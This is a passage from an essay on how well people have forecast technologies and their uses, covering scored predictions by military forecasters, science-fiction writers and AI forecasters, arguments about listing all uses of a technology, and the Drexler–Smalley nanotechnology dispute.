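This is far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues found, mostly because the test was different. A technology counted if, at any time up to 2020, a prototype had passed its tests, a company was selling it, or any country's forces were trying it out, even if nobody was using it regularly. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because armies often don't use a new weapon until a war makes them need it. They also left out statements too vague to score and removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible if research goes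 well" into a plain prediction. Armies may also make some of their forecasts come true by paying for the research.

Perhaps a dozen of the 81 statements predict how a type of machine will be used. The machine is usually a drone, and the predicted uses are scouting, jamming enemy signals, relaying pictures and standing in for satellites. Most of the rest predict that some system will exist or reach a certain performance. The two kinds of statement are hard to separate in this field, because people design most weapons for one purpose and often name them after it, as with sniper detectors.

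### Why computing was easier to forecast

Kott and Perconti found the same divide between fields as Albright. Statements about sensing, communication, command and electronic warfare had an average rating of 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. If a rating of at least 0.5 counts as a success, the forecasters succeeded with 36 of 38 statements in the first group and 30 of 43 in the second. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

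Albright's explanation was that computing had steady trends, already visible in 1967, towards greater capability and lower cost. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a future founder of Intel, had pointed out that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a rate he later revised to every two years. If the cost of a calculation halves every two years, it falls by a factor of 2^16.5, or roughly 93,000, over 33 years, so a job that cost $1,000 in 1967 would cost about a cent in 2000. A forecaster who believed the trend could ask which jobs would be worth doing at a cent but not at $1,000, without knowing how engineers would keep the trend going. Forecasters could not project a similar trend for human hibernation, because there were no early results to extend.

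The explanation is plausible but untested. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, and said their data didn't explain why. Forecasts based on trends can also be wrong. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extrapolating exponential trends, wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year, which did not happen.

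A cost trend also helps only with some uses. A forecaster can use it to predict when a known use, such as keeping a small shop's accounts by computer, will become affordable, but not to identify a use that nobody has thought of.

### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation that employed Muehlhauser, wanted to know how well ordinary thoughtful people predict the future. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that such predictions are worthless. He paid the firm Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because people often call them the "Big Three" of science fiction.

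Arb's researchers searched about a third of the three men's nonfiction and ignored their stories. They marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and noted whether it concerned what technology could do or how technology would interact with the economy or culture. The table shows the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, excluding ambiguous ones. The last column is the first column minus the second.

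| | All predictions correct | What technology could do | Technology with economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers predicted capabilities more accurately than what people and businesses would do with them. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that uses are harder to foresee than performance, but it is indirect. The last column includes social effects as well as uses, and the two kinds of prediction may have differed in difficulty for other reasons.

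Some of the successes were impressive predictions of how people would use technology. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs and to read from books. In the same year, Clarke predicted that, perhaps within fifty years, people could do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. But Asimov also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

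Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, judged Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, and some of his easier successes were safe bets, such as predicting that there would be no time travel. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, similarly concluded for Arb that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

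### How the scorer affects the score

A much harsher critic started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged eight people's predictions as written. The critic could give a percentage to only three of them, because the others' predictions were too vague, too few or too far in the future to judge. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%, and Kurzweil 7% (four of 59). Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had claimed 86% for him, by counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct. Volunteers who rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 found almost three times as many false or mostly false as true or mostly true. Karnofsky used their ratings to put Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

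One of Heinlein's predictions shows how scorers can differ this much. In 1949 he wrote that a continent-wide radar network, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb's scorers first marked this as correct, apparently because aircraft have autopilots and the US Air Force had an airborne command post. A reader objected that Heinlein had meant a central computer that flew the planes, and no such system exists. The scorers agreed that they had been too generous and proposed to change the mark to "ambiguous", which would remove the prediction from the percentage. The reader thought the prediction was wrong.

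The critic would have sided with the reader and counted near misses as misses. Choices like these change the totals considerably. Asimov made 14 ambiguous predictions besides the 52 that Arb scored. Counting them all as wrong lowers his accuracy from 44% to 35%, and counting them all as right raises it to 56%. Two people can even reach opposite conclusions about the same list. Justin Rye found Heinlein's predictions for 2000 laughably inaccurate, while the novelist John C. Wright, in *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions*, called them "both bold and accurate".

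The disagreement is partly about what standard a forecasting record should meet. Karnofsky asked whether people can make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true, while the critic asked whether anyone should rely on them. Asimov's record meets the first standard but arguably not the second. A list of predictions of which half come true would still be very useful to someone preparing for a technology's possible uses, as long as they didn't treat it as a plan.

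The critic rated people who knew their subject well more favorably. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right over roughly five to ten years, though the critic had picked him from memory because his record seemed good.

### Why old records teach so little

In a later review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser looked for systematic evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. Many were too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. To score a 1967 prediction about the number of Americans aged 14 and over, researchers found two sources, but they disagreed,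 and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Someone who gets half their predictions right has done well if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly if they gave each 90%. Most forecasts also lack a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extension of the trend, so nobody can tell how difficult the predictions were. A forecaster could easily get a perfect score by making only safe predictions, such as that people will still use electric light in ten years. Hardly anyone planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

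For uses, the biggest gap is that scorers mark the predictions people made and ignore the developments nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti acknowledged this in their own study. The studies report the share of predicted uses that came true, but to know how much people foresaw, one would need the share of all actual uses that were predicted. If forecasters list 100 uses and 80 come true, they score 80%, but if 400 uses eventually appear, they foresaw only a fifth of them.

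A forecast can be accurate and still miss most of a technology's eventual uses. The 83 drugs that Andriani and colleagues followed had 151 uses at first and 581 by 2013. A list of the original uses would have been almost entirely correct but would have covered about a quarter of the total.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent AI forecasts avoid some of these problems because many forecasters gave probabilities for clearly defined events. But these forecasts cover a few years at most, so they can't replace the older studies.

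In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three standard tests of language models. Across all four questions, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

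An unlikely event can happen even if the forecaster made no mistake. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of a mistake, but they are not four independent tests, because faster improvement in language models caused all of them.

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. On the 38 questions whose outcomes were known, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

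Assessments of past forecasts published in 2026 mostly find that people expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it. Todd judged that events the company heads expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. He said his own forecasts were also too slow.

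Some of the largest errors have been in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a regular survey, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 a mathematician working with the AI model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as reported in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof came 14 years before the deadline, so the experts' forecast was not strictly wrong, but many of them had clearly expected a longer wait. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the 17 forecasters who answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035. The November result does not settle that stricter question, which requires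 the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

People who expected very rapid progress have sometimes expected it too soon. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. By April 2026, a separate *AI 2027 Tracker* counted 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. An earlier essay, *Situational Awareness*, had predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong.

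People surveyed about AI in 2025 predicted its test scores better than its effects outside the tests. The 421 participants, most of whom expected AI to advance quickly, predicted that the best system would score 40% on one difficult mathematics test, and it scored 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine learning research, somewhat too high on a programming test and 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Outside the tests, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that they expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annual revenue of $16 billion. The figure was $30.4 billion, though an outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the gap. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also underestimated AI's use in helping people with only basic training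 to make biological or chemical weapons, giving a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating in this area to "high", which it did.

A longer record of one-year forecasts fits this pattern less well. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. An analysis of the first 59 gave half credit for partly correct answers. The report scored 75% on ten predictions about industry, which includes products and adoption, and 63% on 16 about research, but with so few predictions the difference means little. The misses were more often about timing than direction. For example, the 2018 report predicted that access to chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea would become part of the trade war between the US and China within a year, but this took until about 2022.

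The gap between what AI can do and what people use it for is clearest in everyday tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reviews ten forecasts made that January. One was that AI had about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and in July several systems got perfect scores. Another was that there was about the same chance that an AI could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests by the end of the year, from the invitations to the cake. By August AI systems seemed to have every skill needed, but the blogger could not find a documented case of one organising such a party.

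## Could anyone list all the uses of a technology in advance?

Counting the uses that forecasters missed requires a complete list of possible uses. Several thinkers have argued that nobody could write such a list in advance, however clever or well informed. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that some of the necessary knowledge doesn't exist yet. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that no procedure can generate all the uses of even a simple tool. A third argument is that devices can be combined in too many ways for anyone to check.

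### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper's argument appears in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course, as Marxists hoped to do. He had two main premises:

- The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
- Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.

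He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. Applied to a technology, the argument would be that some of its future uses depend on discoveries nobody has made, and since nobody can state a discovery before making it, nobody can list all the uses now.

Popper thought the second premise was convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post by naimisha_forest, uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper accepted that this short argument was not a proof, and published a longer one in 1982. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that no scientific predictor, human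 or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

MacIntyre retold one of Popper's examples in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and another asks what a wheel is. In explaining the rim, the spokes and the hub, the first person invents the wheel, so nobody else can invent it later. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can rationally predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept. He said "radically" new because people had imagined flying machines long before anyone built one, by combining two ideas they already had, a bird and a machine.

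MacIntyre also argued from mathematics. He imagined a program that could name some of the unproved formulas that mathematicians would prove within ten years, and he thought a theorem of the logician Alonzo Church ruled this out. The theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every formula of arithmetic, whether a proof exists. The argument fails because the program had to name only some of the formulas, and a procedure that cannot sort every formula correctly may still sort many of them.

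The best reply to the wheel example is that people can make useful predictions about a discovery without having made it. The experts who forecast AI's progress on the Millennium Prize Problems didn't need a solution to any of them. Mathematicians also knew a good deal about how a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be used, because for decades they had published theorems that would hold if the hypothesis was true. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a television set.

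This reply is especially strong for uses, because people often know a purpose long before they know of a device that serves it. MacIntyre's speaker could have predicted that somebody would find a way to move a dead mammoth without dragging it. But inventing the wheel would not have enabled the speaker to predict that people would later use wheels to raise water and spin thread.

A more direct objection, from Mises Wire, is that Popper's second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later but nobody knows now, then nobody knows them now. A professor can truthfully tell a class that they won't know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, but this doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that future discoveries will probably affect history, but as a conjecture based on experience. For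 uses, the experience is fairly clear, since the drugs that Andriani and colleagues followed began with only a minority of their eventual uses. So there is good evidence that an early list of uses will be incomplete, but Popper wanted to establish this kind of conclusion by logic alone.

In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2025) examined three similar arguments that social phenomena are unpredictable in principle and found that none succeeds when compared with what social scientists actually do.

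Popper accepted conditional predictions, such as "if X happens, Y will happen", but rejected unconditional prophecies about society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought astronomers could prophesy eclipses only because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself. But many statements about uses are conditional. An engineer in the early 1960s could have said that lasers would carry telephone calls if somebody made clear enough glass fibre, without knowing whether anybody would make it.

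Popper's argument is also about predicting one's own discoveries. An outsider who knows more doesn't face the same difficulty. A physics teacher, for example, can predict fairly well what her pupils will know by the end of the year. The argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that a more capable agent could list uses that people will find only later. The list would still leave out any uses that depended on facts the agent had not yet discovered.

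### The uses of a screwdriver

Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, asked whether anyone could name all the uses of a screwdriver. People can drive screws with it, open paint cans, wedge doors and stab attackers. They can also tie it to a stick, spear fish with it, and rent the spear to other people for a share of the catch. Kauffman made two claims about these uses:

- Their number is indefinite.
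- They have no natural order, whereas the whole numbers do.

He concluded that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver or, in general, find a new one.

Kauffman calls such possibilities "unprestatable", which is different from unpredictable. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die, but anyone can state the six possible results beforehand. Similarly, physicists may be unable to predict where seven balls on a billiard table will go, because tiny measurement errors grow quickly, but they can describe every combination of positions and momenta the balls could have, which they call the phase space. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) argues that biologists cannot do the same for evolution, because the relevant possibilities keep changing. A molecule that does one job in a bacterium may happen to do another that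 helps the bacterium survive in a new environment. If the bacterium's descendants inherit this ability, natural selection can preserve it, and only then can a biologist tell that this property of the molecule mattered.

Kauffman's "adjacent possible" is the set of things that are possible given what exists now but that nobody has yet done. Each new thing changes the set. One of his examples is a man in Tokyo who had a new baby and 2,000 books in a tiny apartment. The man scanned the books into his iPad and sold them, then realised that other people had the same problem. He started a business that scanned their books, sold the paper copies and kept a percentage of the price. The business depended on many small apartments, many book owners and a device like the iPad. In Kauffman's terms, these circumstances enabled the business but did not cause it, and Apple surely had no such business in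 mind when it designed the iPad.

Kauffman gives another example, the invention of the tractor, which he admits "may be only a story". The engineers needed a very large engine, and it broke every chassis they mounted it on. Eventually one of them noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis, with everything else attached to it.

In these examples, people found uses they had not listed, but that doesn't mean they couldn't have listed them. An engineer could have written down the properties of an engine block, including its rigidity, and asked what else each might be good for. For rigidity, a fairly natural answer is holding up the rest of the vehicle.

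Kauffman's conclusion also doesn't follow from his two claims. When fractions are arranged by size, none has a next one, since there is always another fraction between any two, yet mathematicians can list them all in a different order. Kauffman (2014), in *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution*, called the uses of a screwdriver infinite, but an infinite number of uses would not prevent a list either. A simple program that counts through the whole numbers will eventually reach every one of them if it keeps running.

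A program could similarly print every possible string of letters and spaces, shortest first, and any use that people can describe in English would eventually appear. But the list would be worthless, because almost all of it would be nonsense and the program could not tell "spear a fish with it" from "boil an egg with it". It might also print a correct description that nobody alive could understand, because it relied on a concept not yet invented. Kauffman needs to show that no procedure can pick out the real uses, and his two claims do not establish this.

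### Finite and infinite systems

A physicist might object that a workshop contains a finite amount of matter and that, for practical purposes, its parts can be arranged in only a finite number of distinguishable ways. A complete list of arrangements would include a screwdriver holding a door open, but it would not identify that arrangement as a use. Somebody would still have to group the arrangements by what people wanted, and Kauffman points out that "use" is not a term in physics.

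Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, examined whether a list of detailed states also gives a list of the possible ways to group them. When scientists describe air by its temperature, for example, they group together a huge number of arrangements of its molecules. A new use can make a new variable relevant. When engineers begin to use an engine block as a chassis, they have to distinguish blocks by how much they bend, which they may previously have ignored.

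Palessandro separates two questions about these variables. The first is whether anyone can specify in advance a vocabulary of basic distinctions from which people can build every description they might need. The second is whether someone with this vocabulary can work out which of its distinctions will ever matter.

In a finite system that follows known, deterministic rules, the answer to both questions is yes. Two on/off switches have four possible states, and there are 15 ways to group those states, from treating all four as alike to distinguishing every one. Four switches have 16 states and more than ten billion groupings, but the list is still finite. A finite deterministic system must also eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there, so someone can follow it until then and record every distinction that mattered. Palessandro accepts that this could take more time,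 memory or energy than anyone has.

With infinitely many switches, no vocabulary can describe every possible grouping. The distinctions in a vocabulary can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each description may use only finitely many of them, so the descriptions can be numbered too, even if there are infinitely many. The set of all groupings is a larger infinity that can't be numbered this way, so most groupings have no description. This supports Kauffman less than it seems to, because almost all of the groupings left out are arbitrary and correspond to nothing a scientist would want to measure.

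Palessandro therefore built a model in which the vocabulary is complete and showed that the second question can still be unanswerable. The model has these parts:

- An infinite row of hidden digits, each 0 or 1, which never change.
- A display that shows one digit.
- A selector that, at each step, either copies one hidden digit to the display or sets the display to 0.

Predicting the display over the next few steps requires knowing the digit it shows now and the hidden digits the selector will copy. Every variable that could ever matter is already listed as digit 1, digit 2 and so on.

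If the selector copies the digits in order, anyone can say in advance that every digit will eventually matter. But suppose it runs an infinite list of computer programs, one step at a time, switching between them and always returning to each one. When a program finishes, the selector copies the digit with the same number, so digit 57 will matter if and only if program 57 finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. No procedure can therefore tell, for every digit, whether it will ever matter. An observer who waits long enough will find out about any digit that does matter, but has no general way to confirm that a digit never will.

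If uses behaved like these digits, a person could have a complete list of candidate uses and still be unable to work out which ones anybody would ever need. However, Palessandro got this result by letting an unlimited computation control the selector. The result shows that such systems are mathematically possible, but it gives no evidence that screwdrivers or engine blocks belong to one. In a real workshop, the size of the search is the more serious obstacle.

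### Too many combinations

Suppose an inventor has 100 components and wants to check every set of them for a useful product. The number of sets of k components is 100! / (k! × (100 − k)!), where 100! means 100 × 99 × 98 and so on down to 1. The table shows how long the search would take the inventor at 1,000 checks a day, and how long it would take a searcher a thousand times faster.

| Components in each set | Number of sets | At 1,000 checks a day | At 1,000,000 checks a day |
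|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 5 days | 7 minutes |
| 3 | 161,700 | 5 months | 4 hours |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 11 years | 4 days |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 206 years | 75 days |
| 6 | 1,192,052,400 | 3,260 years | 3.3 years |
| 7 | 16,007,560,800 | 43,800 years | 44 years |

In a working life, the slower searcher can finish the sets of four components and the faster one can finish the sets of six, so being a thousand times faster adds only about two components. The number of sets grows by a factor of about 19 from four components to five, 16 from five to six, and 13 from six to seven. A thousandfold increase in speed covers the first two factors, which multiply to about 300, but not all three, which multiply to about 4,000.

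The same arithmetic applies to living things. Longo and colleagues consider proteins made of 200 amino acids, each of which can be any of 20 common kinds. Even if every particle in the universe did nothing but make such proteins, at the fastest rate physics seems to allow, making each possible one once would take about 10^39 times the age of the universe. Most of these proteins will therefore never exist, and nobody will find out by experiment what they could do.

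But an inventor who knows which components to ignore doesn't have to check every set, and this can save far more time than a thousandfold increase in speed. Suppose the inventor knows that only 20 of the 100 components could help with a particular problem. Those 20 have only 77,520 sets of seven, which take 78 days to check at the slower speed. Without this knowledge, the faster searcher would need 44 years to check every set of seven from all 100 components.

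Knowing that two components explode when they touch lets the inventor skip all 152,096 sets of five that contain both, which saves five months of checking. But a bad pair may become useful when somebody adds a third component. A laser and a telephone exchange were a poor combination until engineers connected them with glass fibre. An inventor who had skipped every set containing that pair would have missed the one that later carried calls across the Atlantic.

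The table also understates the number of possibilities, because people can often arrange the same parts in several ways and use each arrangement for several purposes. Kauffman argues that innovations are very often new uses for old objects rather than new combinations of objects with established uses. The fishing spear combines a screwdriver and a stick, but it also puts them to a new use. An inventor who checked every pair of objects would reach that pair fairly soon, but would still have to think of using it to fish.

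Successful combinations can themselves become components. The economist Martin Weitzman modelled this in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), which compares inventors to an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to produce new ones. Suppose that one pair in every hundred gives a useful product. The original 100 components give about 50 new ones, for a total of 150. That creates 6,225 untried pairs, which give about 62 more. After four rounds the inventor has more than 600 components, and a fifth round would mean checking about 142,000 new pairs. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to turn a great many possible ones into something usable.

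### Foreseeing some uses without listing them all

A person who cannot list all the uses of a technology may still foresee many particular ones, as Clarke did with communication satellites. Similarly, nobody can list every sentence that people will speak in English tomorrow, but "good morning" will certainly be one of them. All three arguments are about completeness, so none of them counts against forecasts of particular uses.

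The more a use would change how people currently think, the harder it is to foresee. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (Devereaux and Koppl, 2024) describes three degrees of novelty, taken from earlier work on evolution. In "variation", a known quantity takes a new value. In "innovation", people have to add something to their model of the situation, and in "emergence" they have to change the theory behind it. Giving a larger dose of a medicine for the same disease would be a variation, and a doctor could list many of these almost mechanically. Using the medicine for a different disease, through a mechanism biologists already understand, would be an innovation. A researcher might find it by comparing what the drug does with what is wrong in other diseases. Releasing energy from uranium would have been emergence for a scientist in 1890, who could not have put it on any well-reasoned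 list.

The uses that are easier to list may also be less valuable. Among the drugs that Andriani and colleagues followed, nearly all the big advances in treatment came from uses far from the original one. A forecaster could therefore have listed most of a drug's later uses and still missed the ones that helped patients most.

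## How much of nanotechnology was foreseen?

Nanotechnology is work on matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, about the width of a few atoms. The field is a useful test of foresight because people described it in detail decades before anyone could do much of it. They predicted what physics would allow, when it would happen and what people would use it for. They were much better at predicting what physics would allow than when it would happen.

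"Nanotechnology" has two meanings, which makes the forecasts harder to score. The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word in the 1980s for what he now calls atomically precise manufacturing, which means making products by controlling where individual atoms or small groups of atoms bond. Most researchers use the word more broadly. According to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, many materials scientists associate it with carbon nanotubes and the factories that make computer chips. Most people already carry products of nanotechnology in this broad sense, such as the chips in their phones. Nobody has yet built a factory of Drexler's kind, so nobody can say which of the uses he expected will come about.

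### Designing things that nobody can build yet

Drexler's method is exploratory engineering, which McCray (2015), in *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing*, describes as designing things that people cannot yet build. While an ordinary engineer designs a bridge so that it can be built, an exploratory engineer, as LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* explains, does similar work to find out what some future manufacturing process could produce.

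Drexler's favourite precedent is the space rocket. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an analysis of rocket flight into space, 54 years before the first satellite. He began with a law that nobody disputed, the conservation of momentum, which gives

v = u × ln(M/m).

Here v is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, M is its mass with full tanks, m is its mass with empty ones, and ln is the natural logarithm.

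The engineer next puts in cautious numbers. Reaching orbit takes a gain in speed of about 9 kilometres per second, including an allowance for gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, M/m has to be about 20, so propellant makes up 95% of the rocket's mass at take-off. That leaves 5% for everything else. If the engineer sets aside 10% for tanks and engines, to be safe, the rocket cannot reach orbit even without cargo.

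The engineer can then look for a design that works despite the pessimistic numbers. If the rocket has two stages and drops the first when it is empty, each stage has to supply only half the speed. Propellant then makes up about 78% of the starting mass of each stage, and tanks and engines another 10%. The remaining 12% of the first stage's starting mass is the whole second stage, and 12% of that is cargo. A 100-tonne rocket can therefore carry about 1.5 tonnes of cargo to orbit.

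Nobody in the early twentieth century had the means to build this rocket. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* quotes Drexler's argument that engineers nevertheless understood the physics and could estimate the weight and strength of large aluminium structures. Those who studied the question were therefore confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

Such an analysis gives a lower bound, meaning that later engineers should be able to do at least this well, and probably better. Drexler set out rules for keeping the bound reliable in an appendix to his book *Nanosystems* (1992), which Phoenix quotes in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. An exploratory engineer rejects any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or need a material stronger than those that accepted physics describes. Some of the rejected devices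 may turn out to be possible, but leaving them out only makes the bound more conservative.

The method can't predict when a technology will arrive. The rocket equation was as true in 1903 as in 1957, when the first satellite was launched. The method doesn't find the best design either. In the 1980s Drexler pictured tiny machines that would copy themselves and then build other things. He later decided that this was needlessly complicated and proposed a desktop-sized factory with no self-copying machines (Drexler, 2006, *Engines of Creation 2.0*). The method also can't reveal uses that depend on undiscovered facts. Tsiolkovsky could have worked out that a satellite would stay up, but satellite navigation depends on atomic clocks, and in 1903 nobody knew the physics behind them.

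Showing that a machine would work is also different from showing that people can get from their present tools to building it. Several well-known scientists thought Drexler had skipped the second task. The physicist Sheldon Glashow thought the only crazy part of the idea was the premise that anybody could make such things.

Rockets are also a flattering precedent, because people remember the exploratory designs that worked. Drexler himself had a success with solar sails, which sunlight pushes through space. He designed them in the 1970s, and McCray connected them with LightSail, a small spacecraft that opened its sail in orbit in 2015. But nobody seems to have counted how many careful designs of this kind failed for reasons their designers overlooked.

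### The dispute over placing atoms

The physicist Richard Feynman made the basic argument for atomic control in December 1959, in a talk published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). He said he was describing what people could do under the known laws of physics, unlike anti-gravity, which would be possible only if those laws were wrong. He calculated that printing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin would require shrinking it by a factor of 25,000. The smallest dot in its pictures would still be 32 atoms across, and the electron microscopes of 1959 could have read the result.

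Feynman also suggested a way to reach that scale. A worker would operate a pair of mechanical hands a quarter of normal size, use them to build a set a quarter of that size, and so on. Six rounds would give a lathe about 4,000 times smaller than an ordinary one. He expected trouble because molecular attraction makes very small parts cling together. He compared the operator to a man with molasses all over his hands, and said that an unscrewed nut would not fall off its bolt.

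Eventually, Feynman thought, people might arrange atoms one by one, provided the arrangement was chemically stable. He could see nothing in physics against it.

Drexler took up the question in a 1981 scientific paper. The ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins by joining small molecules in an order set by a genetic message, shows that a machine can build molecules to instructions, and he argued that people could make artificial ones. He presented the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and supplied the calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992). The designs in *Nanosystems* included tools that would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, according to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. Drexler suggested that factories using such tools could make everything that modern industry makes, and more.

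The best-known objections came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms. He compared Drexler's tools to fingers, and thought they would have two faults:

- They would be too fat. A chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around the place where it happens. To control them all, a machine would need many fingers, and there is no room for them because the fingers are made of atoms too.
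- They would be too sticky. An atom would bond to the finger that was carrying it, and the finger would not be able to let go.

Drexler replied that his designs had no fingers. A tool with a reactive group of atoms bonded to its end would bring that group to the right place at the right angle. The surrounding atoms would need no separate control, because the position of the group relative to its target would favour one reaction over the others. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, also work without grasping individual atoms.

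In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, Smalley argued that enzyme-like machines would work only in water, which would limit what they could make. Drexler answered that chemists already used enzymes in other liquids.

The two men were partly arguing about different machines. Drexler complained that Smalley had attacked the self-copying "nanobots" of films and novels. Smalley certainly had those in mind, since he said in September 2001 that they were "simply not possible in our world". Less than a year earlier, he had said that a scientist who calls something impossible is probably wrong. Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote the two remarks together in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

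Phoenix, who worked for a group that promoted responsible development of the technology, argued that scientists should either find a specific mistake in Drexler's calculations or say they did not know. This is a reasonable standard for anyone who declares the idea impossible. The lack of a known mistake is weaker support for the claim that the idea would work, because a complicated design can fail through something nobody thought to calculate. Phoenix accepted that people did not have to believe in the machines just because no one had identified an error.

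In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question at the request of Congress. It concluded that people could calculate properties such as error rates, speed and efficiency in theory, but could not confidently predict what a real system would achieve. It recommended funding experiments that could be compared with the theory. The committee did not endorse the designs, though it did not find the machines impossible either, so Drexler was generous when he later called the assessment favourable.

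Some critics of the designs accepted the general principle. The physicist Richard Jones, in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* on Soft Machines, agreed that people could make working machines out of single molecules, because cells are full of them. But he doubted Drexler's stiff, miniature version of ordinary machinery. He thought the soft, flexible machinery of cells was better suited to a scale at which everything sticks and shakes.

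### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

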